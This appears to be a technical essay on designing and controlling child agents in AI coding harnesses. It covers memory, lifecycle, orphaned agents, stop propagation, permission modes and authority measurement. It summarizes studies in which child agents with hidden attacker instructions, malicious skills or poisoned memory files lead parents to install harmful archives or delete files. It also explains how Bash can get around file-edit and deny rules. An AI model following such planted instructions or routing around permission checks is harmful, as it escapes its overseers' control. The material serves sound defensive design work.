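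The paper's own harness, JAZ, uses a chain of children. When one agent's context fills up, it hands the remaining work to a new child, along with the complete record of the conversation. The record is stored as data that the child can search by writing code, so it does not fill the child's context. In two other arms, each agent handed work to a new child but had to copy over whatever the child would need. Letta, by contrast, is a single conversational agent with a searchable memory.

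| Method | What carries over | Scored tasks passed | Distant-recall tasks passed | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New agent for each task | Nothing | 52.5% | 24.8% | $4.40 |
| Chain of children, smolagents version | What each agent copies | 30.2% | 20.6% | $9.40 |
| Chain of children, JAZ version | What each agent copies | 60.0% | 32.0% | $13.10 |
| Letta | Searchable memory | 70.9% | 61.8% | $42.10 |
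| Chain of children with full record | Complete history | 72.6% | 69.9% | $18.30 |

One exam question near the end, about fictional protocols, shows why the results differed. The student had been taught about one of the protocols 497 tasks earlier. In one JAZ run, the agent that received this question after 69 handovers searched the record for the protocols' names, found the lectures and answered correctly. In the chain that relied on copying, the instructions had been lost after dozens of handovers, so the agent didn't know the question tested recall, and it answered from general knowledge. Letta's search tool returned the question itself or passages about protocols with similar names.

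The results show that persistent information helps, but they do not separate the effect of identity from that of memory. The agent that started afresh on each task had neither a past nor a record of one. The best method preserved the history while repeatedly replacing the agent, so it counts as one agent if agents are identified by history, but as dozens if they are identified by instance. It also beat Letta, which kept a single agent running, but the two used different search tools. A test of identity would give every agent the same record and vary only whether the same instance continued.

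Persistence did not always help. The chain built on smolagents, an existing open-source library, did much worse than starting fresh each time. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results of existing implementations to defects in their prompts and code execution environments.

The same paper also shows that a child's definition can improve through its instances' mistakes without those instances persisting. On AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine everyday apps, a top-level agent sent 417 tasks in batches to new children. Between batches, it studied their failures and revised the instructions and tools it gave to the next ones. The children solved 74.2% of the tasks, compared with 67.5% for agents that worked without these revisions. However, the top-level agent was a larger model and received full test results after each task, which a business would rarely have.

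### Track records, personas and labels

Durable identity could also give an agent a track record. If the reviewer caught nine of the last ten serious bugs, the shop has a reason to rely on it, provided that the model, instructions, tools and memory behind those results are still in place. The shop could record results for a particular version of the definition on a particular model, so that a newly started reviewer would have a track record from its first step. That record would be less reliable if the reviewer has memory, because a growing store of notes can change how it behaves even if everything else stays the same.

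*SemaClaw* argues that mixing an agent's identity with its accumulated knowledge makes its behaviour shift unpredictably as its memory grows. To prevent this, it stores the two separately. A file called SOUL.md contains the agent's role, style and lasting constraints, and stays fixed for the agent's lifetime. Another file holds what the agent has learned, and the current workspace supplies the project's conventions. The agent can move to another workspace without losing its conversation.

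When a conversation reaches 75% of the model's context limit, *SemaClaw*'s harness replaces it with a summary. This removes the text of SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character, so the harness adds it back. Even with the same description, the agent may still perform differently if the notes or the model change.

In *SemaClaw*, the parent also uses these personas to choose a child, matching each task to the agent whose description fits it best. The paper leaves open how well this works when the kinds of task change. The method also relies heavily on the descriptions, so a false one could lead the parent to assign tasks to the wrong agent.

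In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how far parents rely on such labels. They built 1,890 tasks from 30 risky situations, such as installing a skill with hidden harmful instructions. In each task, the parent could not change files itself but could choose among four children. One had private instructions to ignore risks, pursue the attacker's goal or seek control over the work, while the other three served the user.

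Each child had a label that gave its model, its tier ("frontier" or "efficient") or whether it came from the same model family as the parent. Depending on the task, the parent saw a true label, a false label or no label. A false label did not change which model ran the child. The following results come from eight parent models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, in the OpenCode harness.

| What the parent did | True family labels | Reversed family labels |
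| --- | --- | --- |
| Obtained the risky answer | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Gave the risky child a share of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Treated its answer as the main one | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| Let its answer govern what was done | 18.1% | 25.3% |

The rows seem to use different counts, because under true labels the parent gave work to the risky child more often than it obtained the risky answer. The rises of 7 to 15 percentage points in the other rows are therefore safer to rely on than the near-tripling in the first row.

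Swapping the displayed model names of two children had a similar effect, raising the share of tasks in which the risky child received work from 64.2% to 79.1%. Even when the parent had evidence against the risky answer, it adopted that answer more often with swapped names (69.9% of cases) than with true ones (58.0%).

In one run, Minimax-M3 was the parent and the user wanted to install an archive that contained a malicious skill. The parent gave only a read-only search to a child from its own model family that was falsely labelled as coming from another. It gave the installation to a child that was falsely labelled as a relative. That child installed the archive, and the parent had nobody check the result.

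Some of the overall difference may come from the children's actual abilities or their order in the list rather than from the labels. In the paper's three side-by-side examples, the set of models behind the four labels changes along with the label, and in two of them the risky child is also in a different position. A cleaner test would repeat each task with the same models in the same positions and change only the label text.

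Mao and colleagues also tried two remedies with Minimax-M3 in three harnesses. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 combinations of harness and measure. Keeping the labels but proving them genuine raised the score for harm remaining at the end in all three harnesses, from 17.6 to 24.1 out of 100 in OpenCode and from 16.7 to 16.9 in OpenClaw. Hiding the labels lowered that score only in OpenClaw. Proving a child's identity can stop an impostor without showing that the child's advice is safe.

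None of these labels included past results, so the study doesn't test whether parents make good use of a real track record. It does show that a parent may give a name more weight than the available evidence. An organization that wants reviewers to earn trust should show the parent the reviewers' past results as well as their names.

### Answering for past work

Another argument for durable identity is that people need to know which agent to hold to account. If a customer is charged twice, the shop must find the agent that made the faulty change, understand why the agent made it and prevent the error from happening again. A durable agent helps more with some of these tasks than with others.

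To find out which child agent took an action, a developer needs an identifier and a log that outlast the task, but the agent itself can end. Claude Code stores each child's transcript under its identifier, separately from the main conversation, so a developer can trace an edit to the child that made it without restarting that child. A credential used only by that child would let the developer trace its actions in other systems too.

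A better reason to keep a child resumable is to understand the mistake. The developer can ask the fixer why it changed the retry logic, and it will answer with its full history in context. This may save time, but the model generates the answer afterward from the transcript, so it could be plausible but wrong. The developer still has to check it against the record.

To prevent a child agent's mistake from recurring, people usually have to change the instructions, tools, model or notes. Retiring the faulty instance achieves little if the next one starts from the same definition. The instance also cannot compensate the customer, so a durable identity helps people trace a mistake but does not relieve them of responsibility for it.

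### The case for disposable children

The alternative is to end each child after its task and start the next one from the definition alone. The strongest reason for doing this is that histories and notes accumulate errors as well as knowledge. A child that inherits a wrong note may follow it, as Hu and Ramachandran's models often did.

*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a separate memory does not reliably beat keeping the full history in context. The paper tested agents on chains of related tasks, such as buying a camera and then a lens that fits it. All the agents used the same small OpenAI model. An agent with the full history in its context completed 16% of the chains on average, while agents with one of nine memory or retrieval systems completed between 12% and 20%.

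The full history fell furthest behind the other systems on the tasks with the longest records. In web searches whose records averaged more than 120,000 tokens, 6% of the chains succeeded with the full history. Eight of the nine systems did better, and the best reached 28%. He et al. attribute this partly to early mistakes that stay in the context and affect later decisions. Every method carried something forward, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would do better with no memory. Disposing of a child also removes corrections, so if an error comes from the model or the definition, each new child can make it again.

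Disposable children are also easy to replace. If one crashes or goes off course, the harness can start another, as long as the replacement can do the job from its definition and task message. In StuLife, the loss from starting afresh depended on the task. Starting afresh scored 45 percentage points below the chain with the full record on the 207 distant-recall tasks, and about 13 points below it on the other 732 scored tasks, calculated from the published averages. It also cost about 0.9 cents for each task passed, against 2.7 cents for the chain. Starting afresh may be enough for a job like checking one release note, but a long migration would probably suffer.

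The remaining reason is security. A child may read a web page or file that contains malicious instructions, and ending the child after its task keeps it from carrying them into another. But this works only if the instructions exist nowhere outside the child's context. In one of Mao and colleagues' tests, a user asked for an agent's memory file to be restored from a backup that described deleting a particular file as routine cleaning. One child exposed the instruction without acting on it. Another copied the instruction into the memory file and deleted the file it named, and the instruction was still in memory at the end of the test.

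A child can give a safe answer and still leave an unsafe rule in memory. In another test, with GPT-5.6-Sol as the parent, a child saved a rule to memory at the user's request that permission checks be skipped for system directories. In the next session, the children refused to display the system's password file, but none of them removed the rule.

Ending those children would not have helped, because the text was in a file that their successors could read. This is especially important with Claude Code's memory field, which places the opening part of the notes in a new child's instructions. The shop can still use a new reviewer for each upgrade and let it learn from earlier ones, as long as a developer checks changes to the notes before the next reviewer reads them.

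## How child agents are started, resumed and ended

After the fixer returns its report, the parent may need the fixer again, for example if a test fails an hour later. The harness therefore needs one way to end a child's current run and another to end the child permanently. It also needs rules about who may do either, and about what happens to a child whose parent has ended.

### The states of a child agent

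Products divide a child's life differently, but eight terms cover the stages:

- Created: the harness has given the child an identifier, instructions and a parent, but the child has not yet called the model.
- Running: the child is calling the model or using a tool.
- Waiting: the child cannot continue until something arrives, such as a permission or a report from a child of its own.
- Finished: the child has returned its report, which may be incomplete.
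- Stopped: someone or something else ended the run before the child finished.
- Resumed: a finished or stopped child is running again with its history.
- Orphaned: the child is still running or waiting, but its parent has ended.
- Retired: the child can never run again.

The table shows who can move a child from one state to another.

| Change | Who can cause it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing to created | A parent with the right to start children, or the user | A Claude Code user starts a fork with a command |
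| Created to running | The harness | Claude Code starts most children in the background, so the parent can keep working |
| Running to waiting | The child, by asking for something it lacks | A reviewer starts a child to check one finding and waits for its report |
| Waiting to running | Whoever supplies the missing item | The user grants a permission |
| Running to finished | The child, or the harness when a limit runs out | A Claude Code child reaches its limit on turns, and the harness marks its output as partial |
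| Running or waiting to stopped | The user, the parent or a failure | The parent cancels a search it no longer needs |
| Finished or stopped to resumed | The parent, the user or another child with a messaging tool | The parent sends the fixer a failed test |
| Running or waiting to orphaned | The parent, by ending first | The parent crashes during the upgrade |
| Any state to retired | The parent, a person or the harness | The harness deletes everything the child needs to run |

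In Claude Code, whether Claude can restart a stopped child agent depends on who stopped it. If Claude stopped the child, a later message from Claude starts it again. If the user stopped it, according to Anthropic, Claude Code rejects the message and reports to Claude that the child was cancelled. The user can restart the child by typing into its transcript while the child is still listed on screen, and Claude's messages can then resume it again.

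Resuming a child can also change who receives its report. In an interactive session, one Claude Code child can resume another, which then reports to the child that resumed it instead of to the main conversation. Claude Code makes an exception when a child messages an agent it reports to. Without this exception, a child that asked its finished parent a question would receive its parent's report, and each would be waiting for the other.

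*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that keeps all its agents' records in Git, a version control system. The harness uses only three states (running, asleep and done) and works out an agent's state from the records each time instead of storing it. This avoids a common error, in which a crash kills the fixer but its stored status is still "running".

L3M removes an agent in two steps. Retiring the agent deletes its working directory and the record of what it may do, so nothing can run as that agent again. A later step, collecting, deletes its inbox and its own copy of its instructions. L3M keeps the log of the agent's conversation after both steps, so a developer can still find out why a retired fixer made a particular edit.

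### Agents as operating-system processes

Operating systems have managed a similar lifecycle for decades. They create a process for each program that starts, give the process a number and reclaim its memory when it ends. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) makes every agent a process of this kind, following POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems. The agent's identity is its process number, and its task is an argument that cannot change after the process starts. When the agent ends, it returns a number from 0 to 255, where 0 means success.

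| Step | Operation | What carries over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start a child | fork | The child gets copies of the parent's environment variables (short named values), but its own number, task and context window |
| Renew | exec | The agent keeps its number, parent, task, open files and environment variables, but loses its context |
| End | exit | Files on disk remain, and the parent receives the result |

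The name "fork" means something different here from what it means in Claude Code, where a fork copies the parent's conversation.

The exec operation lets an agent clear a full context and continue the same task without ending. The agent first saves its progress in files or environment variables. In one run, an agent looking for a particular passage in 178,000 tokens of conversation used exec nine times. Across eight samples, agents that read the text in pieces and could use exec always succeeded, while loading the whole text at once failed on five. Ke presents these runs as evidence that the design works, but does not claim that it outperforms other systems.

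A child agent resumed in Claude Code keeps both its identifier and its history. A Quine agent, by contrast, can keep its process ID but lose its history, and after it exits, the operating system can give that ID to an unrelated process. Anything a Quine agent learned survives only if the agent wrote it to a file.

The operating system can also cap how much memory or how many processes an agent uses and end any process that exceeds the cap, whatever text the model produces. But it does not count model calls, so Quine has separate limits on turns and time.

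Delegation can expand quickly even under a tight limit on turns. In another of Ke's runs, an agent had eight turns to search 1,000 files for one that did not contain random text. It started ten children, and some of those started 25 more in total. One request produced 36 agents on three levels, a total that no single agent had chosen.

### Limits on depth and number

Claude Code limits the depth of such a tree and the number of children running at once. By default, children can start their own children down to three layers below the main conversation. An ordinary child on the third layer does not receive the Agent tool, so it has to do all its work itself. A fork on that layer still has the tool in its list, but using it returns an error. When 20 children are already running, a request for another fails, and Claude receives an error with an instruction not to retry.

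Neither limit caps the total number of children. If the parent starts ten children, each of them starts ten more, and each of those starts another ten, the tree contains 1,110 children without exceeding the depth limit. The limit of 20 only spreads them over time.

Resumption weakens the limit further, because a resumed child takes up one of the 20 places but Claude Code does not check whether one is free. If 20 children are running and Claude resumes five finished ones, 25 run at once, and Claude Code refuses new children until six have ended. Forks that the user starts by command also skip the check. Lowering the limit to control costs therefore restricts new children without capping the total amount of activity.

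Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, a guide to the open-source agent Hermes, gives a default limit of ten children at once, which a user can raise to any number. If the parent asks for more than the limit in one batch, Hermes returns an error instead of running the first ten, so the parent cannot mistake part of the work for all of it.

Limiting the number of agents also helps the people who supervise them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines failures including agent populations that replicate and oversight that becomes overloaded before a person can intervene.

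*LCM* replaces a fixed depth limit with its rule that a delegating child must keep part of the work. If the child cannot name any work it will keep, the harness refuses the request and tells it to do the job itself. The paper reports no runaway delegation in its evaluation. But the rule relies on a description written by a model, and a child could keep a trivial piece each time and pass on nearly everything else. The rule also exempts an agent that splits its work into parallel tasks, so the tree can still grow wide. A numerical limit would still be a useful backstop.

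### Lending a budget

A budget limits the total directly. In L3M, a parent lends each child part of its own "fuel", which counts model calls. Suppose the parent in the payment upgrade has 100 calls left. It lends 40 to the fixer and 30 to the reviewer, which leaves it with 30. If it then tries to lend 35 to a researcher, the harness refuses. The fixer can lend some of its 40 calls to its own children, but it cannot create more calls.

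Eisenach and colleagues prove part of this in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The proof covers one round of lending:

sum of the new children's limits + what the parent has left ≤ the parent's own limit

It does not cover later loans and returns. When a child retires, its loan goes back to the parent, so the total over a whole run depends on whether the harness also returns the calls the child has already made. If it did, a parent could start and retire children indefinitely on one budget.

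L3M also gives each agent one of three spawning levels. At "off", the agent cannot start children. At "drive", it can start only children that retire when the call that started them returns. At "persist", it can start children that continue afterwards. A reviewer that wants one finding checked needs only "drive", while an agent that creates the watcher needs "persist". The paper's experiments measure L3M's tool restrictions and its review of risky calls, but not how the budgets or spawning levels affect an agent's work.

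### Should a child end before its parent?

A harness can require every child agent to end no later than its parent, or it can let a child keep running after its parent ends. The first rule ensures that the parent is still running to receive the child's report and to correct or stop the child. But the parent must then either wait for slow work to finish or lose it.

In an interactive terminal session of Claude Code, a child that has started background children of its own does not finish until they report. When Claude Code runs without an interactive session and fork mode is off, a child can finish while its own children are still working. Those remaining children then report to the main conversation.

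Hermes extends the stricter rule to the programs that a child starts, such as a build or a test server. When the child finishes, the harness ends any that are still running. Before then, the child can transfer to the parent up to three programs that need to keep running, with a sentence explaining the purpose of each. The parent is notified when each one ends and can end it early, so a program that outlives the child always has an owner.

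L3M handles long-lived work by letting the parent sleep. An agent with nothing to do has no process running, but it remains the parent of its children, and a message from one of them can wake it. Retiring an agent retires its whole subtree, so a persistent child can work while its parent is asleep but not after its parent retires.

In the payment upgrade, the researcher, fixer, reviewer and deployer should all end before the parent, because their results matter only to this job. The watcher should last for years, so the shop should start it from something that will also last, such as a persistent main agent or a schedule that a developer maintains. If any other child has to outlive its parent, the harness should record beforehand who will receive its report, whose budget it uses, who can stop it and when it must end.

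### Orphaned agents

A child can become an orphan when its parent crashes, finishes without waiting for it, or is stopped by a signal that does not reach the child. Suppose the parent crashes while the fixer is editing the shop's code. The developer opens a new session, and the new parent starts a second fixer. Both fixers are now changing the same ten files, and the first has no parent to report to. The first fixer can keep editing and spending money until it finishes, it reaches a limit, or its credentials expire.

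Running agents as processes does not prevent this. Ke writes that when an agent exits, the system releases any child processes the agent has not waited for. Under POSIX, however, those processes can keep running, and the operating system assigns them a new parent, normally a system process that cleans up after they end but does not use their results. A harness that runs agents as processes therefore has to find and end orphaned processes itself.

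A child may also report that a leftover program, such as a test server, is running when the harness has just ended it. Hermes adds to the child's result a list of the programs it ended, so the parent does not have to rely on the child's account.

The harness can stop an orphan, give it a new parent, or let it finish and keep the report. Keeping the report requires storage that survives a crash. Hermes saves a background child's result to disk before delivering it, so a restart between those two steps does not lose it.

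If Hermes itself stops while a child is running, it does not resume that child later. It records the outcome as "unknown", because it cannot confirm whether the child's actions in other systems took place. For the deployer, this is much safer than "failed", because the new payment code may already be live and somebody should check before starting another deployer. L3M can also leave an outcome uncertain, because it performs an action and records the result in two separate steps, and a crash can happen between them. After a crash, it can still repair the agent's conversation by treating whatever was unfinished as interrupted.

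### Four rules for starting and stopping agents

*When Child Inherits* gives formal rules for some of these questions. In its model, agents form a tree with a main agent at the top, and every other agent has exactly one parent. Each agent has a set of rights, which may include starting children ("spawn") and stopping them ("kill"). An agent with the right to spawn can add a child to the tree and give it rights and a role, which determines the tools the child may use. The agent also sets how much memory the child inherits and whether the child lasts for one task or persists.

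Agent a may stop agent b only if:

kill ∈ κ(a), and either (a, b) ∈ E or a = a₀

Here κ(a) is the set of a's rights, E is the set of parent-child pairs and a₀ is the main agent. According to the paper's explanation of the formula, a parent may stop any of its descendants, but under the formula an ordinary parent can stop only its direct children. The model also has no step for removing an agent that has ended. If a parent disappears, its child no longer has the one parent that the model requires, and only the main agent could still stop the child.

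The researchers used four rules to assess three open-source agent frameworks. They tested every rule on OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, and compared its design with those of Hermes and Agent Zero.

| Rule | OpenClaw | Hermes and Agent Zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory: a child has only the part of its parent's memory that its settings allow | Broken | Partly kept, because the parent selects what the child receives |
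| Resources: a child can use only the tools its role needs | Broken | Broken, but harder to exploit |
| Updates: a correction made after the child starts also reaches the child | Broken | Broken |
| Termination: only its parent or the main agent can stop a child | Broken | Does not arise, because they lack the long-lived conversational children that broke the rule |

In the memory test, a child created to tell jokes about history followed a file-reading rule that the researchers had given only to the main agent. In the resources test, a child ran a program unrelated to its task and set it to start automatically, and OpenClaw neither blocked this nor asked for confirmation. In the updates test, the main agent certified a shared file as safe although a child had changed it. In the termination test, a child that reported the price of Bitcoin stopped a sibling that was tracking it.

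The researchers repeated the tests with models from five other companies, and the same failures occurred with all five. This supports their view that the framework is the cause, and that it would have to enforce the rules whatever the model outputs. They give no failure rates, so the tests don't show how often these failures happen.

Two of the results also depend on what the owner wanted. OpenClaw broke the memory rule only if the owner meant the child to inherit less than everything. In the termination test, the researchers told the first child directly to stop the second, which the owner of both agents is entitled to do. The danger is that OpenClaw had no check to distinguish that order from one that reached the child through its inherited context.

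The paper proposes a registry to enforce the rules on resources and termination. When a parent starts a child, the harness records which tools the child may use and which agents it may stop. The harness then checks every tool call and every attempt to stop an agent against that record. If one child tries to stop a sibling, the harness holds the request and asks their parent.

Nobody can change a registry entry after the child starts, so no later message can widen the child's rights and the parent cannot narrow them. If the developer decides halfway through that the fixer should only read files, the parent has to end the fixer and start a new one.

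### Correcting a child that has already started

Suppose the parent starts the fixer at 10:00 with a brief that includes "if a charge fails, try it again up to three times". At 10:10 the developer explains that the new library already retries failed charges, so a second set of retries could charge some customers twice. The parent now has the correction in its context, but the fixer does not. As the experiments on inherited notes showed, outdated text can lead a child to a wrong answer.

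*When Child Inherits* proposes a revocation log for this situation. The parent and its children can all read the log, and nobody can delete or change an entry. It would work like this:

1. The harness divides the parent's memory into labelled segments before it starts the fixer. The retry instruction is segment 7.
2. At 10:10 the parent adds an entry to the log: "revoke, segment 7, 10:10".
3. At 10:15 the fixer is about to edit the retry code. It first checks whether the log contains a revocation of segment 7 made after 10:00, when it received the instruction.
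4. It finds one, so it must no longer act on the instruction, even though the text is still in its context.

The log entry contains the kind of change, the segment and the time, but no replacement text, so the fixer still has to find out what to do instead. Any edits it made before 10:10 remain in the code. The fixer may also have copied the instruction into its own plan, which is not part of segment 7.

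A model might forget to consult the log, so the paper also suggests a stronger version in which the harness performs the check whenever an agent tries to save its work. The harness can easily detect a change to a file the work depends on, but if the work depends on an instruction, the harness would have to identify which sentences in the fixer's context led to an edit, which is much harder. The paper's test of the updates rule involved a shared file, and it reports no measurements of the log in use.

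The formal condition also needs adjusting to check for both revocations and updates. It treats an item as valid unless someone has revoked its segment, but the paper's explanation of how the log would have prevented the file error relies on an entry marked "update".

In Claude Code, a parent agent can correct a child partway through its task by sending it a message, and the child follows the new directions within its existing permissions. Unlike a log entry, the message can include the new instruction. But the parent has to keep track of which children have the old instruction, which is harder if a child has passed it on to children of its own. In Quine, a child's task cannot change after the start, so the parent has to send the correction through a file or another channel, or start a new child.

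L3M lets a parent attach a trigger to a child, such as one that wakes the child whenever the project's main branch changes. The child's model cannot remove the trigger, so each worker should be notified of every change, though it might not act on them. The shop could combine these methods, using a log entry to block the old instruction and a message to supply the new one.

### Sending a stop down the tree

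If the developer cancels the whole upgrade, the parent, its children and any agents those children have started should all stop. In Hermes, the stop command ends the session's background children and every descendant whose result they are waiting for. Each background child is marked "interrupted" and returns its partial output. An ordinary follow-up message does not cancel background work, so a user who writes "actually, forget the upgrade" may also need to use the stop command.

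If a parent agent ends before its children, they are orphans until the stop signal reaches them. L3M avoids this by retiring the deepest agents first. In general, though, stopping from the bottom leaves the agents above running, and one of them might start a replacement for a missing child. A safe stop therefore needs two passes. On the way down, the harness prevents every agent in the subtree from starting or resuming children. On the way back up, it ends the agents one level at a time, saves their partial work and ends the programs they started.

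The harness should deliver a stop request to each agent directly instead of relying on agents to pass it on. An agent may fail to forward the request, and one that is waiting for a long test may not read a message until the test ends. The formula in *When Child Inherits* creates a similar problem, because under it an ordinary parent cannot stop its grandchildren directly. If the child between them has crashed or does not cooperate, the request has to go to the main agent. Unix signals need the same care, because a signal sent to one process does not automatically reach the processes it started.

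A cancelled agent should also stay cancelled. In Claude Code, a message can resume a child that Claude stopped earlier. This is useful if the stop was a mistake, but risky after a cancelled upgrade. L3M's retirement suits cancellation better because it removes the agent's ability to run but keeps the log for investigation.

Stopping an agent does not undo its work. L3M can restore files it saved before an edit, but it cannot take back a web request or code already sent to another machine. Suppose the deployer has updated one of the shop's two payment servers when the stop arrives. Ending the deployer immediately would leave the two servers running different versions. Before the deployer starts, the developer should decide whether a stop at that point means updating the second server or restoring the first. The harness needs a way to carry out that decision even if the deployer has crashed.

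## How much authority a child agent holds

A child agent's authority determines what it can do before it is stopped. Developers usually try to limit that authority by choosing the child's tools. But a child with only a few tools can still have a great deal of authority, because those tools can produce the same results as the ones it wasn't given.

### Permission and authority

A permission covers a single tool or operation, while authority covers every outcome an agent can bring about. For example, a reviewer without an editing tool could still change the shop's code using Bash, the Claude Code tool that runs command-line commands. The developer may not want to remove Bash, because the reviewer may need it to run the tests.

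Anthropic's guide to child agents contains almost the same setup. Its sample definition allows Bash and three tools for reading and searching files, and the guide states that the child can't edit or write files. The child has no editing tools, but it can still change files through Bash. Anthropic is more careful about a similar case in its guide to permissions, which warns that limiting the sites the web-fetching tool may visit does not cut an agent off from the rest of the network if the agent has Bash. Guidance from the University of Vermont describes Claude Code's file tools and Bash as two paths to the same files, and notes that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other.

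When a shell command sends its output to a file, Claude Code checks that file against the developer's rules for edits. This check depends on how the command is worded, so it can miss files written by a program that the command starts. For a limit that does not depend on wording, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses that commands can reach.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* separates four layers of control: instructions, permission rules, sandboxing, and operating-system isolation. Only the instructions are advisory. A reviewer agent told to "change nothing" will probably comply, but the instruction does not reduce its authority.

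A child agent can also have less authority than its permissions would allow. A child with permission to run the deployment command cannot deploy anything if it has no key to the shop's servers.

### Least privilege and attenuation

Least privilege is the principle that each participant should have only the authority its task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975, in a paper on protecting information in computer systems. Attenuation is a rule about delegation: each act of delegation may narrow authority but never widen it. If A(parent) is the set of outcomes the parent can bring about, the rule is:

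A(child) ⊆ A(parent)

A child agent can satisfy attenuation without satisfying least privilege, and vice versa. If the researcher receives an exact copy of its parent's authority, attenuation holds because the researcher's authority is no wider than the parent's. But the researcher only needs to read, so it has far more authority than least privilege allows. The deployer might have the opposite problem. It needs a key to the payment servers, and if it receives one that its parent lacks, it can satisfy least privilege but violates attenuation.

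The drawback of strict attenuation is that the agent at the top must hold all the authority that any agent below it will need. In the payment upgrade, the parent would hold the deployment key for the whole job just to lend it for four minutes. The developer can avoid this by giving the key directly to the deployer. The parent can still influence what goes live, because it writes the deployer's task message, but the developer's approval before the release would limit that influence.

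Claude Code supports direct grants of this kind. An agent definition can name an MCP server, a program that offers extra tools to agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. If the definition describes the server in full, Claude Code connects the child to it when the child starts and disconnects it when the child finishes. This gives the child tools that the main conversation doesn't get.

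Both principles concern outcomes, so comparing tool lists cannot show whether a child satisfies them. If the reviewer has only four of the parent's twenty tools but one is an unrestricted shell, A(child) may still equal A(parent). The harness also has to enforce the limits while the child runs, which OpenClaw failed to do when one of its children ran a program unrelated to its task. When the child acts in other companies' systems, its credentials have to include those limits.

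### How permissions reach a child in Claude Code

A child's authority in Claude Code depends on its tools, on the session's permission rules and on its permission mode.

By default, a child has the main conversation's tools with some removed. Unless the child is a fork, Claude Code withholds a short list of tools, including the one for ending the main conversation. It also gives fewer built-in tools to children that run in the background, as most do. The same definition can therefore give a child different tools depending on how it runs, usually without an error message. Background children keep Bash and the editing tools, so they still have most of the main conversation's authority.

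A developer can narrow the child's tools further by listing which to keep or remove, but this works only on whole tools. If the developer tries to remove a single shell command in the child's definition, such as the one that sends code to the shared repository, Claude Code removes the entire shell from the child. To block only that command, the developer has to write a rule in the settings, which also applies to the main conversation.

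These rules can deny an action, require the user's approval or allow it. Claude Code checks them in that order and applies the first one that matches, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Deny rules hold in every permission mode, but they match the text of a command. They therefore cover the form of the command that Claude usually writes, and Anthropic states that they are not a security boundary around the program itself.

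A hook, a script that Claude Code runs before a tool call, can limit what one child does. In Anthropic's example, a child uses Bash to query a database, and the hook blocks any command that contains one of a list of write operations. The child also has instructions to refuse requests to change data, and the hook is a backup if it doesn't.

The permission mode settles most of the actions that no rule has decided:

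- Manual: Claude Code asks the user before most edits, shell commands and network requests.
- Accept edits: it lets file edits and common file commands through if they stay inside the working directory.
- Plan: Claude researches and proposes changes, and edits normally wait until the user approves the plan.
- Auto: a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user.
- Don't ask: Claude Code denies an action that would otherwise need the user's approval.
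- Bypass permissions: it skips nearly all approval prompts.

A definition can set a mode for the child, but the main conversation's mode determines whether that setting has any effect.

| Main conversation's mode | The child's mode |
| --- | --- |
| Auto, accept edits or bypass permissions | The same as the main conversation's, whatever the definition sets |
| Plan | Plan, whatever the definition sets |
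| Manual or don't ask | The one in the definition, but never bypass permissions, and auto only if it is available |

A child whose definition sets no mode inherits the main conversation's. The first row matters most for safety, because a reviewer that the developer set to plan mode still runs in auto mode if the main conversation is in auto mode. The main conversation is now usually in auto mode. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in it from 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In later versions, interactive terminal sessions on every plan also start in auto mode, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes.

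The last row also allows a child to have more authority than its parent. If the main conversation is in Manual mode and the fixer's definition sets accept edits, the fixer can change files without asking the user, while its parent has to ask. This breaks attenuation, although the developer, not the parent, wrote the definition. Claude Code prevents the largest increase by never letting a definition switch a child to bypass permissions. It also ignores the mode in definitions that come with a plugin, because the developer may not have read them.

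In auto mode, the child's tool list, hooks and deny rules still apply. Removing the shell and editing tools is therefore a safer way to keep a reviewer from changing files than setting a strict mode, which Claude Code may ignore. The classifier reviews the child's actions under the main conversation's rules and reviews the child's work again before Claude Code delivers the report.

A child's request can also widen its parent's authority. When a background child needs permission, the user can grant it for the rest of the session, and Claude Code then applies it to every agent in the session, including the main conversation. If the fixer asks to run a command that uploads a test build, and the developer chooses not to be asked again, every agent in the session can then run that command without asking. Claude Code can also save the approval of a shell command as a rule for the repository, so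 that it applies to future sessions.

### Measuring authority by outcomes

Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, developed a way to measure the authority that a system's settings produce. It has four steps.

1. List the outcomes. The researchers wrote a list of 599, called Agent-599, ranging from reading a file of secrets to deploying software. Each entry fixes the target, the starting conditions and the test for completion. A deployment, for example, counts only if the running application changes. The entries specify results instead of tools, so the same list works for every product.
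2. For each outcome, find the groups that can bring it about. A group consists of principals, the people or agents to whom authority is granted and actions are attributed. It is sufficient if its members can achieve the outcome under the system's rules with no further help.
3. Keep the minimal sufficient coalitions. These are the sufficient groups that would fail if any one member left.
4. Repeat this for every situation that the settings allow, and pool the coalitions. Children start and end during a session, so a single moment would miss some of them.

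Suppose the outcome is that the new payment code goes live. The coalitions depend on how the shop arranges its keys and approvals.

| Arrangement | Minimal sufficient coalitions |
| --- | --- |
| No agent has the deployment key | None |
| The deployer has the key | {deployer} |
| The deployer has the key, but the server also requires the developer's approval | {deployer, developer} |
| Two deployers each have the key | {deployer 1} and {deployer 2} |

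In the second arrangement, the deployer and the researcher together are also sufficient for the outcome, but the deployer doesn't need the researcher. The pair is not minimal, so the researcher gets no credit.

Three measures can be calculated from the coalitions. In the formulas, X is the full list of outcomes and R is the set of outcomes that at least one coalition can bring about. For an outcome x, m(x) is the size of the smallest coalition that can bring it about, and d(p, x) is the size of the smallest such coalition that includes the principal p.

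System Authority is the share of the list that the system can achieve at all:

v = |R| / |X|

Authority Separation is the average number of principals that an achievable outcome requires:

m̄ = (sum of m(x) over all x in R) / |R|

Principal Authority measures one participant:

a(p) = (sum of 1/d(p, x) over all x in X) / |X|

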